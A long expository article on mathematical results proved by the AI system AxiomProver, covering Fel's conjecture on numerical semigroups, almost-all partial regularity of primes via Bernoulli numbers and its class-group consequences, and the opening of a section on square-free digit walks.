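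The formula also determines the sign of the alternating sums. Fel had noted that the conjecture would make every K_p positive. Both parts of K_p come from averages of powers of nonnegative numbers, and the last part is always positive when there are at least two generators. So C_n has the sign (−1)^m for every n ≥ m, however the syzygies are arranged.

### Why Fel's own method became so complicated

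In 2020 Fel began with the same relation between the gaps and the Hilbert series, but took derivatives at z = 1. Differentiating z^n three times and setting z = 1 gives n(n − 1)(n − 2) = n³ − 3n² + 2n, but he needed n³. For the gap polynomial of ⟨3, 5⟩, the third derivative at z = 1 is therefore G₃ − 3G₂ + 2G₁ = 416 − 210 + 28 = 234. Fel had to use Stirling numbers, which are the coefficients in such expansions, to extract the power sums. Differentiating e^(nt) three times with respect to t and setting t = 0 gives n³ directly.

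The generators made matters worse. One of the terms in Fel's fourth derivative is

−(σ₄ − 110σ₂ + 360σ₁ − 251m)/120.

The corresponding term of T₄(σ) is just −σ₄/120. The number of generators, m, appears throughout Fel's intermediate expressions but cancels out of the final formulas. Substituting e^t avoids these extra terms.

### What the proof does not use

The syzygy degrees come from commutative algebra, but the proof uses very little of it. It uses the fact that Q_S is a polynomial and defines C_n from its coefficients, so it does not require the number of syzygies at each level. Chen and colleagues concede that this definition is "somewhat ad hoc", but it is enough for the theorem. Two syzygies of the same degree at neighbouring levels cancel in Q_S and in every C_n.

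The proof does not use the fact that S is a semigroup, meaning that the sum of two payable amounts is always payable. The same formula holds for any finite set of positive integers as the "gaps" and any list of positive integers as the generators, provided Q_S is defined by the same equation.

For example, take the generators 3 and 5 but declare that 3 is the only gap, which makes no sense as a coin problem. Then

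1 − Q_S(z) = −z − z² + z³ + z⁵ + z⁷ − z⁸ + z¹¹,

and the signed sum of the squares of the exponents is −1 − 4 + 9 + 25 + 49 − 64 + 121 = 135. Fel's formula gives K₀ = 1 + 3.5 = 4.5, so C₂ should be 15 × 2 × 4.5 = 135, as it is.

Fel's conjecture is thus a special case of an identity about finite sets of numbers. Semigroups matter because they give the exponents of Q_S an algebraic meaning. For example, the semigroup ⟨5, 6, 8, 9⟩ has 17 syzygy degrees, and the alternating sum of their fourth powers is 959,040. The semigroup has five gaps, and its generators have sum 28 and product 2,160, so the formula gives the same value, 2,160 × 4! × (5 + (28 − 1)/2) = 959,040, without using the syzygy degrees.

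### How hard was the conjecture?

Axiom Math chose the problem partly because it expected a proof to require "real algebra, not just a clever one-liner", and afterwards emphasized the amount of bookkeeping. Lean does require a lot of it, since every manipulation of a series needs its own justification. But the argument is short on paper. Chen and colleagues divide it into seven lemmas, most of which take a few lines to prove. The substitution z = e^t is a standard way to turn exponents into power sums.

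The least obvious ingredient is the product formula for A(t), which was missing when Fel made the conjecture. In *Symmetric polynomials associated with numerical semigroups*, Fel calculated T₀ to T₇ with Mathematica. He thought it "unlikely" that anyone would find a general formula by looking at the results. For two variables, though, he wrote T_n(x, y)/n! as the sum of

x^a y^b/((a + 1)!(b + 1)!)

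over all a and b that add up to n. This is exactly the coefficient of t^n in the product of (e^(xt) − 1)/(xt) and (e^(yt) − 1)/(yt). He was therefore close to the general product in 2020.

In July 2025, Amdeberhan and colleagues proved an equivalent description for any number of variables, using the series (e^z − 1)/z. In December 2025, Rubinstein listed that series in a table with the generating functions of the Bernoulli, Euler and Hermite polynomials. The main ingredient was therefore in print about seven months before Axiom Math announced the proof. The remaining steps were to combine it with the relation Fel had started from in 2020 and to recognize that B(t) produces the δ's.

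Fel and Ono, who co-wrote the July 2025 paper, evidently did not notice, or did not pursue, the short route from its formula for T_n to the conjecture. Very few other people were in a position to find it. One was Rubinstein, who had written a paper with Fel on gap power sums in 2007. The conjecture seems to have stayed open because its few specialists approached it through derivatives or focused on other properties of T_n, rather than because many mathematicians had worked on it at length and failed.

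AxiomProver nevertheless found a proof that the specialists had not published, and they can now use the formula for every p. No independent proof or published generalization seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and specialists have said little about the argument in public.

A related paper, Grinfeld's *Power sums of the roots of gap polynomials irreducible numerical semigroups* (2026), studies the roots of gap polynomials instead of their exponents. Its theorem covers symmetric semigroups, in which exactly one of i and F − i is payable for each i from 0 to the largest gap F. The semigroup ⟨3, 5⟩ is symmetric, with F = 7. Its gap polynomial z + z² + z⁴ + z⁷ has seven complex roots, and the sum of their gth powers is 0 whenever g is one of the gaps 1, 2, 4 and 7. For 3, which is not a gap, the sum is −3. Grinfeld cites Fel's papers for the connection with symmetric polynomials, but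 the proof uses Newton's identities, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients, and does not need Fel's formula.

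## Partially regular primes and Fermat's Last Theorem

The Bernoulli numbers, which appeared in the coefficients of Fel's polynomials, also determine which cases of Fermat's Last Theorem Ernst Kummer could prove around 1850. His method works for a prime exponent p if p divides none of the numerators in a certain list of Bernoulli numbers. AxiomProver proved that almost every prime p divides none of the numerators at the beginning of that list.

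### Kummer's approach

Fermat's Last Theorem is that x^n + y^n = z^n has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Every such n is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, and a solution for n would give one for each divisor of n. Fermat proved the case n = 4, so it is enough to prove the theorem when n is an odd prime p.

Factoring helps with equations of this kind. When n = 2, for example, y² = (z − x)(z + x). If the two factors have no common divisor, each must itself be a square, as in 3² = (5 − 4)(5 + 4) = 1 × 9. Kummer applied the same idea to pth powers. With ζ = e^(2πi/p), a complex number whose pth power is 1,

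x^p + y^p = (x + y)(x + ζy)(x + ζ²y)…(x + ζ^(p−1)y).

The factors are cyclotomic integers, which are sums of whole-number multiples of powers of ζ. If their product is a pth power z^p and they have no common divisor, each factor ought to be a pth power times a unit (a number that divides 1). Kummer could derive a contradiction from this.

The step requires unique factorization into primes, which can fail outside the ordinary whole numbers. Among the numbers a + b√−5, for instance, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits further. For cyclotomic integers, unique factorization first fails at p = 23.

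Kummer restored unique factorization by introducing "ideal" factors, which mathematicians now describe as sets of numbers called ideals. The multiples of a single number form an ideal, called principal, but there can be others. Ideals always factor uniquely. They fall into finitely many classes, which form the class group, and the principal ideals make up one of these classes. The number of classes is called the class number. The numbers themselves factor uniquely exactly when the class number is 1.

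In Kummer's argument, the ideal of multiples of x + ζy is the pth power of some ideal I, so the pth power of the class of I is trivial. If p does not divide the class number, only the trivial class has a trivial pth power, so I is principal and x + ζy is a unit times a pth power, as required. Kummer called a prime p regular if it does not divide the class number. The class number for p = 23 is 3, so 23 is regular even though unique factorization fails. For p = 37 the class number is 37, so the argument does not apply.

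### The test by Bernoulli numbers

Class numbers are hard to compute, but Kummer found a test that doesn't require them. It uses the Bernoulli numbers B_n, whose exponential generating function is t/(e^t − 1). B_n is 0 for every odd n > 1, and the first values for even n are as follows.

| n | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B_n | 1/6 | −1/30 | 1/42 | −1/30 | 5/66 | −691/2730 | 7/6 | −3617/510 | 43867/798 |

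An odd prime p is regular exactly when it divides none of the numerators of B_2, B_4, …, B_(p−3). For p = 11, the list stops at B_8 and every numerator is 1 or −1, so 11 is regular. The prime 691 is irregular because its list includes B_12, whose numerator is −691. B_10 has numerator 5, but 5 is still regular because its list contains only B_2, whose numerator is 1.

The smallest irregular prime is 37. It divides the numerator of B_32, which is −7,709,321,041,217 = −37 × 683 × 305,065,927. Kummer's theorem therefore covers every exponent from 3 to 36. The only irregular primes below 100 are 37, 59 and 67.

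Kummer also discovered that B_n/n ≡ B_m/m (mod p) whenever the even indices n and m leave the same nonzero remainder when divided by p − 1. For p = 7, the fractions B_2/2 = 1/12 and B_8/8 = −1/240 differ by 7/80, whose numerator is divisible by 7. Kellner explains in *On irregular prime power divisors of the Bernoulli numbers* that every prime factor of the numerator of B_n/n is therefore irregular. Dividing by n removes regular prime factors, such as the 5 in the numerator of B_10.

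### How common are regular primes?

K. L. Jensen proved in 1915 that there are infinitely many irregular primes, and Leonard Carlitz later found a short proof. Suppose there were only finitely many, and let n be a large common multiple of p − 1 for every irregular prime p. Karl von Staudt and Thomas Clausen proved that the denominator of B_n is the product of all primes ℓ for which ℓ − 1 divides n. For n = 12, for example, it is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 13 = 2,730. Every irregular prime would therefore divide the denominator of B_n, and none could divide the numerator of B_n/n. But for large n this fraction is greater than 1 in absolute value, so its numerator has a prime factor, and that factor must be irregular, which is a contradiction.

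Most primes appear to be regular, but nobody has proved that there are infinitely many regular primes. *Regular primes* (Cook, 2026) still described the question as open on December 3, 2026. Showing that a prime p is regular requires ruling out divisibility by p for all (p − 3)/2 numerators, while a single numerator divisible by p shows that it is irregular.

In 1964, Carl Ludwig Siegel predicted the proportions of regular and irregular primes. *Irregular primes with respect to Genocchi numbers and Artin's primitive root conjecture* (Hu, Kim and colleagues, 2018) gives the reasoning. If p divides each numerator with probability 1/p, independently of the others, it is regular with probability (1 − 1/p)^((p−3)/2). As p grows, this approaches 1/√e, or about 60.65%, which leaves about 39.35% for the irregular primes. In 2000, Holden noted in *First-Hit Analysis of Algorithms for Computing Quadratic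 Irregularity* that mathematicians had made little or no progress towards proving the assumption about the numerators.

The numerical evidence is strong. Hart, Harvey and Ong (2016), in *Irregular primes to two billion*, tested all 105,097,564 odd primes below 2^31, using about 8.6 million core-hours. For each prime, they counted how many numerators in its list the prime divides.

| Numerators divisible by p | Number of primes | Share | Predicted share |
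|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (regular) | 63,751,120 | 60.66% | 60.65% |
| 1 | 31,873,681 | 30.33% | 30.33% |
| 2 | 7,963,496 | 7.58% | 7.58% |
| 3 | 1,326,171 | 1.26% | 1.26% |
| 4 or more | 183,096 | 0.17% | 0.18% |

The record holder, 1,767,218,027, divides nine of them.

### The theorem on partial regularity

Since regularity is so hard to prove in bulk, Chen and colleagues consider only an initial part of each prime's list. For a fixed α greater than 1/2, they call p partially regular if it divides no numerator of B_2k with

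2k ≤ √p/(log p)^α.

They prove that at most C × X/(log X)^(2α) primes up to X fail this condition, where C is a constant. They report that C = 10 works for every α once X is large enough.

There are about X/log X primes up to X, so the exceptions make up at most about C/(log X)^(2α−1) of them. This bound tends to 0 because 2α is greater than 1. At α = 1/2 it would be constant, so it would not show that almost all primes are partially regular. The bound also falls slowly. With α = 1 and C = 10 it is 10/log X, which is still about 4% when X is 10^100.

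Actual exceptions are much rarer. For α = 1, three primes from the table of Bernoulli numbers show how the condition works:

| p | Divides the numerator of | √p/log p | Partially regular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 691 | B_12 | 4.0 | yes |
| 3,617 | B_16 | 7.3 | yes |
| 43,867 | B_18 | 19.6 | no |

The prime 43,867 is the smallest exception for α = 1. A smaller α gives a longer list and can create more exceptions. For α = 0.6, the limit for 3,617 rises to 17.0, past 16, so 3,617 becomes an exception.

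For a prime near a million and α = 1, the limit is 72, so the condition covers only 36 of about 500,000 numerators. On Siegel's assumption, the chance that such a prime divides one of those 36 is about 36 in a million. The theorem does not need this assumption, but its limit is probably much lower than it could be. The assumption suggests that almost all primes p divide none of the numerators up to any limit that is a vanishing fraction of p.

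It also gives no new cases of Fermat's Last Theorem, because Kummer's argument needs the whole list. For example, the prime 37 is irregular, but it is partially regular for α = 1 because its limit is less than 2, which leaves nothing to check. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor used other methods to complete a proof for all exponents in the 1990s. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude agents wrote a Lean version, which the number theorist Kevin Buzzard compiled and checked, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Partial regularity is now of interest mainly for what it implies about class groups.

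### The pieces of the class group

For each a from 1 to p − 1, replacing ζ by ζ^a gives a symmetry of the cyclotomic integers that also permutes the ideal classes. The classes whose order is a power of p form a subgroup A of the class group, and A is trivial exactly when p is regular. The symmetries split A into p − 1 pieces A_0, A_1, …, A_(p−2), called eigenspaces. On A_i, the symmetry for a raises every class to the same power, with an exponent congruent to a^i modulo p.

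The Bernoulli numbers determine which odd-numbered pieces are nontrivial. For 2k from 2 to p − 3, A_(p−2k) is nontrivial exactly when p divides the numerator of B_2k (the Herbrand–Ribet theorem). When p = 37, B_32 is the only Bernoulli number in this range whose numerator is divisible by 37, so A_5 is the only nontrivial odd piece. For a partially regular prime, A_(p−2k) is trivial for every 2k up to the limit.

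No comparable criterion is known for the even pieces. The Kummer–Vandiver conjecture is that they are all trivial for every p. By Heinrich-Wolfgang Leopoldt's reflection theorem, if A_2k is nontrivial, then so is A_(p−2k). Together with the criterion for the odd pieces, this shows that A_2k is trivial whenever p does not divide the numerator of B_2k. For p = 37, this proves that the even pieces other than A_32 are trivial.

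Chen and colleagues apply this to their theorem and obtain a partial Vandiver statement. For almost every prime p, the pieces A_2, A_4, A_6, … are trivial up to the limit √p/(log p)^α. They cite the full Herbrand–Ribet theorem but need only the half that Jacques Herbrand proved in 1932, that if an odd piece is nontrivial, then p divides the corresponding numerator. Ken Ribet proved the harder converse in 1976.

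The full conjecture was still open in September 2026, when Guo and Tao listed what was known in *Density of Vanishing of Certain Eigenspaces of Cyclotomic Class Groups*. Hart and colleagues had verified it for every prime below 2^31, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Lawrence Washington's heuristic suggests that the number of counterexamples up to X grows like log log X, which is only about 3 when X is 2^31. The analogous conjecture for function fields, where polynomials replace whole numbers, is false.

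Most earlier partial results concern one piece at a time but hold for every prime. Masato Kurihara proved that A_(p−3) is always trivial. Other mathematicians proved the same for A_2, A_4, …, A_32, and Guo and Tao added A_34. Their proof shows how Herbrand's theorem and reflection reduce such a question to a finite calculation. The numerator of B_34 is 17 × 151,628,697,551, and only the larger prime could make A_34 nontrivial, so Guo and Tao had to check only that one.

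Christophe Soulé proved that for each odd n ≥ 5, A_(p−n) is trivial whenever log p exceeds n^(224n⁴). For n = 7, this lower bound on log p has more than 450,000 digits. The partial regularity theorem covers a number of pieces that grows with p, but it allows exceptional primes.

Guo and Tao then proved density results for pieces with much larger indices. For example, they showed that for almost all primes p that leave remainder 5 when divided by 8, certain odd and even pieces with indices close to p/4 and 3p/4 are trivial. Their method uses the distribution of values of L-functions, which are related to the Riemann zeta function.

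### Zeta values, cusp forms and K-groups

Bernoulli numbers appear in several other parts of number theory, and Chen and colleagues derive a consequence in each. The simplest follows from Euler's formula for the Riemann zeta function, ζ(1 − 2k) = −B_2k/(2k). For almost every prime p, and every 2k up to the limit, p divides neither the numerator nor the denominator of ζ(1 − 2k).

In p-adic arithmetic, a number is small if it is divisible by a high power of p, and has size 1 if p divides neither its numerator nor its denominator. Tomio Kubota and Leopoldt constructed p-adic L-functions, which are functions of a p-adic variable that agree with the zeta values apart from a simple factor. Chen and colleagues show that, for almost every p, the functions with indices 2k up to the limit have size 1 at every p-adic integer, so they have no zeros there.

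They deduce this from the main conjecture of Iwasawa theory, a deep theorem that Barry Mazur and Wiles proved in 1984, but Kummer's congruences are enough. The function for 2k takes the value −(1 − p^(n−1))B_n/n at 1 − n for every positive integer n congruent to 2k modulo p − 1. These values are all congruent to −B_2k/(2k) modulo p, so they have size 1. The points 1 − n come arbitrarily close, in the p-adic sense, to every p-adic integer, and the function is continuous, so it has size 1 everywhere.

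Ramanujan's tau function gives the coefficients of q(1 − q)^24(1 − q²)^24(1 − q³)^24…, which expands to a series beginning q − 24q² + 252q³. This series is a cusp form of weight 12. Its nth coefficient is congruent modulo 691 to the sum of the eleventh powers of the divisors of n. For n = 2, that sum is 1 + 2,048 = 2,049, which differs from −24 by 2,073 = 3 × 691. The prime 691 appears because it divides the numerator of the Bernoulli number B_12.

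For almost every p, no such congruence modulo p exists in any weight 2k up to the limit. The sums of divisor powers are the coefficients of an Eisenstein series with constant term −B_2k/(4k). If a cusp form had the same coefficients modulo p, subtracting it from the series would leave only this constant, which is not 0 modulo p. But H. P. F. Swinnerton-Dyer's work on modular forms modulo p implies that a nonzero constant can occur only in weights divisible by p − 1, and 2k is less than p − 1.

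The algebraic K-groups of the integers are a sequence of groups that generalize the class group and the group of units. An odd prime divides the size of K_(4k−2) exactly when it divides the numerator of B_2k/(4k). For example, K_22 has 691 elements. So for almost every p, the groups K_(4k−2) with 2k up to the limit have no elements of order p. This criterion depends on the Quillen–Lichtenbaum conjecture. Chen and colleagues credit its proof to Armand Borel and others, but the decisive step was later work by Vladimir Voevodsky and Markus Rost.

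### A congruence that needs no regularity

Chen and colleagues list one more consequence for almost every p, that

1^(2k) + 2^(2k) + … + (p − 1)^(2k) ≡ pB_2k (mod p²).

This classical congruence holds for every prime p greater than 2k + 1, regular or not. For p = 5 and 2k = 2, the sum is 30 ≡ 5 (mod 25). The right-hand side is 5/6, which is also congruent to 5 because 6 × 5 = 30 ≡ 5.

The general case follows from Faulhaber's formula for sums of powers. The left-hand side equals pB_2k plus terms containing p² or a higher power of p. By the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, the denominators in these terms have no prime factor greater than 2k + 1, so they cannot cancel any factor of p. Every term after the first is therefore 0 modulo p².

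The congruence holds even for p = 37 and 2k = 32, where both sides are 0 modulo 37². If p is partially regular, the sum is also not divisible by p² for any 2k up to the limit.

### Was it an open problem?

Axiom Math's *Primes* says the theorem answers "an open problem", and its subtitle mentions a 350-year-old question, which is Fermat's. Chen and colleagues name nobody who had already asked whether almost all primes are partially regular. They introduce the question themselves, as one suggested by Jensen's theorem and Siegel's prediction. The Chen–Gendron and Fel conjectures, by contrast, were already in print.

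The theorem appears to be new, as Chen and colleagues believe. They thank Ribet, among others, for comments on an earlier version. Guo and Tao, who survey the partial results on Vandiver's conjecture, credit the density statement to Chen and colleagues and mention no predecessor. Axiom Math now links to a journal version as well as the preprint.

In earlier work, Florian Luca, Amalia Pizarro-Madariaga and Carl Pomerance proved a lower bound, quoted by Hu and colleagues, for the number of irregular primes up to X. The bound grows slightly more slowly than log log X, although Hart and colleagues found more than 41 million irregular primes below 2^31. A lower bound guarantees that some irregular primes exist, whereas Chen and colleagues needed an upper bound on the primes that divide an early numerator.

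The statement is probably new because nobody had asked for it, rather than because nobody could prove it. Chen and colleagues describe their methods as standard for experts in analytic number theory, and the proof consists mainly of counting how many primes can divide the first few Bernoulli numerators.

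## How partial regularity was proved for almost all primes

A prime p is an exception to partial regularity if it divides the numerator of a Bernoulli number whose index is at most √p/(log p)^α. The early numerators grow quickly, but they are too small to have many prime factors between them. The proof multiplies them together and bounds the number of distinct primes that can divide the product, without identifying those primes.

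### A small case

Take α = 1 and the primes below 50,000. The limit √p/log p is about 20.7 at p = 50,000, and no prime below that has a higher limit. Every exception below 50,000 therefore divides the numerator of one of B_2, B_4, …, B_20. Apart from signs, these numerators are

1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 691, 7, 3,617, 43,867 and 174,611.

Their product is about 6.7 × 10^17. The smallest number with 16 different prime factors is 2 × 3 × 5 × … × 53, or about 3.3 × 10^19, so at most 15 primes divide the product. Therefore at most 15 of the 5,133 primes below 50,000 are exceptions.

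The true number is smaller. Since 174,611 = 283 × 617, only seven primes divide the product, and of these only 43,867 has a high enough limit. The next table gives the limits for the three largest of the seven, and its middle columns show how the limit falls as α increases.

| p | Divides the numerator of | Limit as α approaches 1/2 | Limit for α = 0.6 | Limit for α = 1 | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
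| 691 | B_12 | 10.3 | 8.5 | 4.0 | for no α above 1/2 |
| 3,617 | B_16 | 21.0 | 17.0 | 7.3 | for α up to about 0.63 |
| 43,867 | B_18 | 64.1 | 50.5 | 19.6 | for α up to about 1.04 |

### One limit for every prime up to X

In general, each prime has its own limit, which makes the exceptions awkward to count. Chen and colleagues replace all these limits with the one for X,

m = √X/(log X)^α, rounded down.

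This is valid if the limit for p is never above the limit for X. The function √t/(log t)^α increases once t is larger than e^(2α), so the condition can fail only for primes below e^(2α). There are finitely many of these, and Chen and colleagues absorb them into the constant C. This is not actually necessary, because the function decreases up to e^(2α) and is less than 2 at t = 3, so an odd prime in that range has no numerators to check.

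Every exception up to X therefore divides the numerator of some B_n with n even and at most m.

### The size of a Bernoulli number

Euler found the sum of the series ζ(n) = 1 + 1/2^n + 1/3^n + … for every even n. Solved for the Bernoulli number, his formula is

|B_n| = 2 × n! × ζ(n)/(2π)^n.

For n = 12, the factor 2 × 12!/(2π)^12 is 0.25305, and ζ(12) is only slightly more than 1. The exact value, 691/2730, is 0.25311.

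Since ζ(n) is less than 2, |B_n| is less than 4 × n!/(2π)^n. This bounds the fraction but not its numerator, which can be large if the denominator is also large. The proof therefore also needs a bound on the denominator.

### The von Staudt–Clausen theorem

The von Staudt–Clausen theorem, published in 1840, provides this bound. In full, it says that for every even n ≥ 2, adding 1/ℓ to B_n for each prime ℓ such that ℓ − 1 divides n gives a whole number. For n = 12, the primes are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 13, and

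−691/2730 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + 1/13 = 1.

The rule from the previous section, that the denominator of B_n is the product of these primes, follows from this.

One proof starts from an explicit formula,

B_n = S_0/1 + S_1/2 + S_2/3 + … + S_n/(n + 1),

where S_j is the sum of (−1)^i (j choose i) i^n over i from 0 to j. Each S_j is a whole number and a multiple of j!. The question is which of the fractions S_j/(j + 1) are not whole numbers.

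If j + 1 is composite and larger than 4, it divides j!, so the fraction is a whole number. For j + 1 = 4, the numerator is 3 × 2^n − 3^n − 3, which is a multiple of 4 when n is even.

That leaves the case where j + 1 is a prime ℓ. The coefficients (−1)^i (ℓ − 1 choose i) are congruent to 1 modulo ℓ, so S_j is congruent to 1^n + 2^n + … + (ℓ − 1)^n. If ℓ − 1 divides n, every term is congruent to 1 by Fermat's little theorem, and the sum is congruent to −1. The fraction is then a whole number minus 1/ℓ. If ℓ − 1 does not divide n, the sum is congruent to 0 and the fraction is a whole number. Adding up the fractions gives the theorem.

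Chen and colleagues need only a weak consequence. The primes in the denominator are distinct and at most n + 1, so the denominator is at most (n + 1)!. This bound is very loose. For example, the denominator of B_42 is 2 × 3 × 7 × 43 = 1,806, whereas 43! has 53 digits.

### From size to prime factors

Multiplying the two bounds shows that the numerator of B_n is less than

4 × n! × (n + 1)!/(2π)^n.

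For n = 12 this bound is about 3.2 billion, although the numerator is only 691. The proof still works because it uses logarithms. The logarithm of the true numerator grows like n log n and the logarithm of the bound like 2n log n, so the overestimate affects only a constant factor.

Let P_m be the product of the numerators of B_2, B_4, …, up to index m, ignoring signs. There are about m/2 of them, each with a logarithm of at most a constant times m log m. So log P_m is at most a constant times m² log m. (Chen and colleagues take the product up to B_2m, which is further than they need but changes only the constant.)

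The next step bounds the number of different prime factors a number N can have, which the small case did using 2 × 3 × 5 × … × 47. If N has t different prime factors, it is at least as large as the product of the first t primes, whose logarithm is roughly t log t. So N has at most a constant times log N/log log N different prime factors. Chen and colleagues obtain this bound from the prime number theorem, which justifies the estimate X/log X for the number of primes up to X, but they use only rough versions of the theorem, of a kind that Pafnuty Chebyshev proved in the 1850s, decades before anyone proved the full theorem.

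Now take N = P_m. The numerator log P_m is at most a constant times m² log m. For large m, the last few Bernoulli numbers alone are big enough to make the denominator log log P_m at least log m. The two factors of log m cancel, so the number of primes dividing P_m is at most a constant times m².

Every exception up to X is one of these primes. Since m is at most √X/(log X)^α, the number of exceptions is at most

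C × X/(log X)^(2α),

which is the theorem.

### A shorter count

If p is an exception because it divides the numerator of B_n, then n is less than √p, so p is greater than n². The proof doesn't use this bound and allows for prime factors of P_m as small as 2, 3 and 5. Using the bound gives a shorter argument that needs no information about how the primes are distributed.

Suppose t exceptions divide the numerator of B_n, where n is below each exception's limit. Their product divides the numerator and is greater than n^(2t). The bound in the previous subsection implies that the numerator is less than n^(2n), because n! is at most n^n and the factor 4(n + 1) is smaller than (2π)^n. So t is less than n. The numerator of B_2 accounts for at most 1 exception, that of B_4 for at most 3, that of B_6 for at most 5, and so on. The first j odd numbers sum to j², and there are at most m/2 even indices,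 so there are at most m²/4 exceptions up to X.

The constant C = 1/4 therefore works for every α above 1/2, and for every X instead of only for large X.

### The constant 10

The theorem AxiomProver first proved has an unspecified constant C that might depend on α. In a separate experiment, Axiom Math gave the system more resources, including a Lean library about the prime number theorem that Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao had started. AxiomProver then proved that C = 10 works for every α, and Chen and colleagues added this to the paper as a remark. They record in their notes to the Lean files that the library turned out to be unnecessary. The new proof did not use the full von Staudt–Clausen theorem either, because AxiomProver derived the bound on the denominator directly.

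Multiplying the estimates in the written proof gives a constant of about 32 for large X, so 10 is an improvement. But 10 is still far from the best possible value, and the difference matters for any X that a computer can reach. The table below compares the bounds for α = 1. The last column gives the expected number of exceptions if each prime p divided each numerator with probability 1/p.

| X | Primes up to X | Bound with C = 10 | Bound from the shorter count | Expected number |
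|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,133 | 4,271 | 100 | 2.5 |
| One million | 78,498 | about 52,400 | 1,296 | 7 |
| One trillion | 37.6 billion | 13.1 billion | 327 million | 1,560 |

With C = 10, the theorem would still allow about a third of the primes up to a trillion to be exceptions, while the shorter count allows fewer than 1%. The small case showed that there is exactly one exception up to 50,000, where the expected number is 2.5.

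### Why the method stops near √p

The number of primes that could divide the early numerators grows like m², and there are about X/log X primes up to X, so the method works only if m is small compared with √(X/log X). At α = 1/2, the shorter count still shows that at least about three quarters of all primes have no exceptional numerator, but it does not show this for almost all primes. The exact power of the logarithm has no special meaning, since the limit could also be √(p/log p) divided by log log p or by any other function that tends to infinity.

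More careful estimates would not get much further. The numerator of B_n has a logarithm of about n log n, so it can have about n/2 prime factors of size n². Together, the numerators up to index m can have about m²/8 such factors. Once m reaches about 2.8 × √(X/log X), this is enough to include every prime up to X, so an argument that uses only the size of the numerators cannot rule out that every prime is an exception.

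The actual numerators have far fewer large prime factors than their size allows. The numerator of B_34, 17 × 151,628,697,551, is large enough to have four prime factors above 34², but it has only one. The numerator of B_42 is large enough to have six above 42², but it is itself a 22-digit prime. For α = 1, each numerator from B_24 to B_34 produces exactly one exception, its largest prime factor. Extending the theorem by this route would require proving that the numerators usually have a few large prime factors instead of many moderate ones.

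Nobody knows how to do that. Kellner cites B_42 as one reason a general description of the prime factors seems impossible, and calls the large irregular factors of the early numerators the greatest mystery of the Bernoulli numbers.

The proof is easy to adapt because it relies on the size of the numerators. Chen and colleagues remark that a similar theorem holds for generalized Bernoulli numbers, which are attached to periodic functions called Dirichlet characters. The numerators of these numbers are also bounded in size, though their prime factors are just as poorly understood.

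### How far the result should extend

On Siegel's assumption, almost all primes should pass for any limit whose ratio to p tends to zero. In *Irregular primes to 163 million*, Buhler and Harvey (2009) treat each numerator as a trial that succeeds if p divides it. Checking the indices up to a fraction c of p takes cp/2 trials, and the chance of no success is about e^(−c/2), or 99.5% for c = 1/100. For a prime near a trillion, √p/log p is about 36,000, while one millionth of p is a million.

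This prediction depends on both the number of successes and where they fall. Holden's *Distribution of Values of Real Quadratic Zeta Functions* mentions a conjecture by K. Wooldridge that the fractions 2k/p, taken over all cases where p divides the numerator of B_2k, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The most irregular prime known, 1,767,218,027, found by Hart and colleagues, is consistent with this conjecture. Its nine fractions run from 0.036 to 0.958. Its smallest index, 63,562,190, is far above the limit of 1,974 for α = 1, so the prime is partially regular.

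The data on how many numerators each prime divides also fit the prediction well, though not perfectly. Across all primes below 2^31, Hart and colleagues found a deviation from the prediction; one at least as large would occur by chance only about 5.5% of the time. When they split the primes into 16 intervals, only one interval showed a fairly large deviation, which is unsurprising among 16.

A similar assumption failed when Holden tested it for the primes 3 and 5 in 303,957 real quadratic fields, using values of L-functions in place of Bernoulli numbers. Under the assumption, the prime should have divided none of the relevant values in 65% of cases, but the observed share was 56%. Because the test varied the field and used only the two smallest odd primes, it is weak evidence about Bernoulli numerators and large primes, but it does show why number theorists want a proof.

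Guo and Tao also used information about distribution to obtain their results for indices near p/4 and 3p/4. For each prime p > 5 that leaves remainder 5 when divided by 8, they construct a positive integer G such that p divides G exactly when p divides the numerator of B_((p+3)/4) or B_((3p+1)/4). For p = 13, these are B_4 and B_10, and G = 2.

The ratio G/p is a product of two L-function values divided by π². Guo and Tao prove that, as p varies, these ratios have a limiting distribution in which every single value has probability zero. If p divides G, the ratio is a whole number, so the share of these primes for which p divides G tends to zero. The method reaches much larger indices than the counting proof, but it handles only two numerators for each prime, not the whole initial stretch that the counting proof covers.

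### How hard was the proof?

Axiom Math called the proof of the result about class groups "far from a one-liner". That result also depends on the theorems of Herbrand and Leopoldt, which AxiomProver did not have to prove. Its task was the counting theorem, whose main idea fits in one sentence, so Chen and colleagues' more modest description of the methods as standard is more accurate. They include sieve methods among these, but their written proof contains no sieve.

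An expert who had thought of the question could probably have answered it in an afternoon. Euler's formula, the von Staudt–Clausen theorem and Chebyshev's estimates were all available by the 1850s, when Kummer was working on regular primes. AxiomProver's task was longer than the written proof because it also had to prove the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, which human authors can cite.

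## Dead ends among square-free numbers

AxiomProver's fourth result is also about density, but it comes from a game. A player starts with a square-free number and appends digits one at a time, keeping every number square-free. Starting from 5, the player can't append 6, because 56 = 2³ × 7 is a multiple of 4, but can append 1, because 51 = 3 × 17. From 51, the player can't append 3, because 513 = 3³ × 19, but can append 9, because 519 = 3 × 173. So 5, 51, 519 is the start of a square-free walk.

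Miller, Peng and colleagues (2020) conjectured in *Walking to Infinity Along Some Number Theory sequences* that such a walk can go on for ever. They had first looked at primes, where walks tend to end early. Only 83 primes stay prime each time one removes the last digit, down to a single digit. The largest is 73,939,133, so a walk that starts from a one-digit prime never gets past eight digits. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, so a large prime is unlikely to have a prime among its ten possible continuations.

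Even among large numbers, square-free numbers have density ρ = 6/π², or about 60.8%, so about six of the ten digits should work at a typical step. A walk that starts from 2 and always appends the smallest digit that works goes to 21, 210, 2101 and 21010, and eventually reaches a 17-digit number. In the 2024 journal version, Miller and colleagues add that they don't expect this walk to end soon.

A player who reaches a dead end N still gets stuck, because none of N's ten continuations, from 10N to 10N + 9, is square-free.

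### The random model

Testing long walks is slow because the only known general way to tell whether a large number is square-free is to factor it. Miller and colleagues therefore studied a random version of the game, in which each continuation is square-free with probability ρ, independently of the others.

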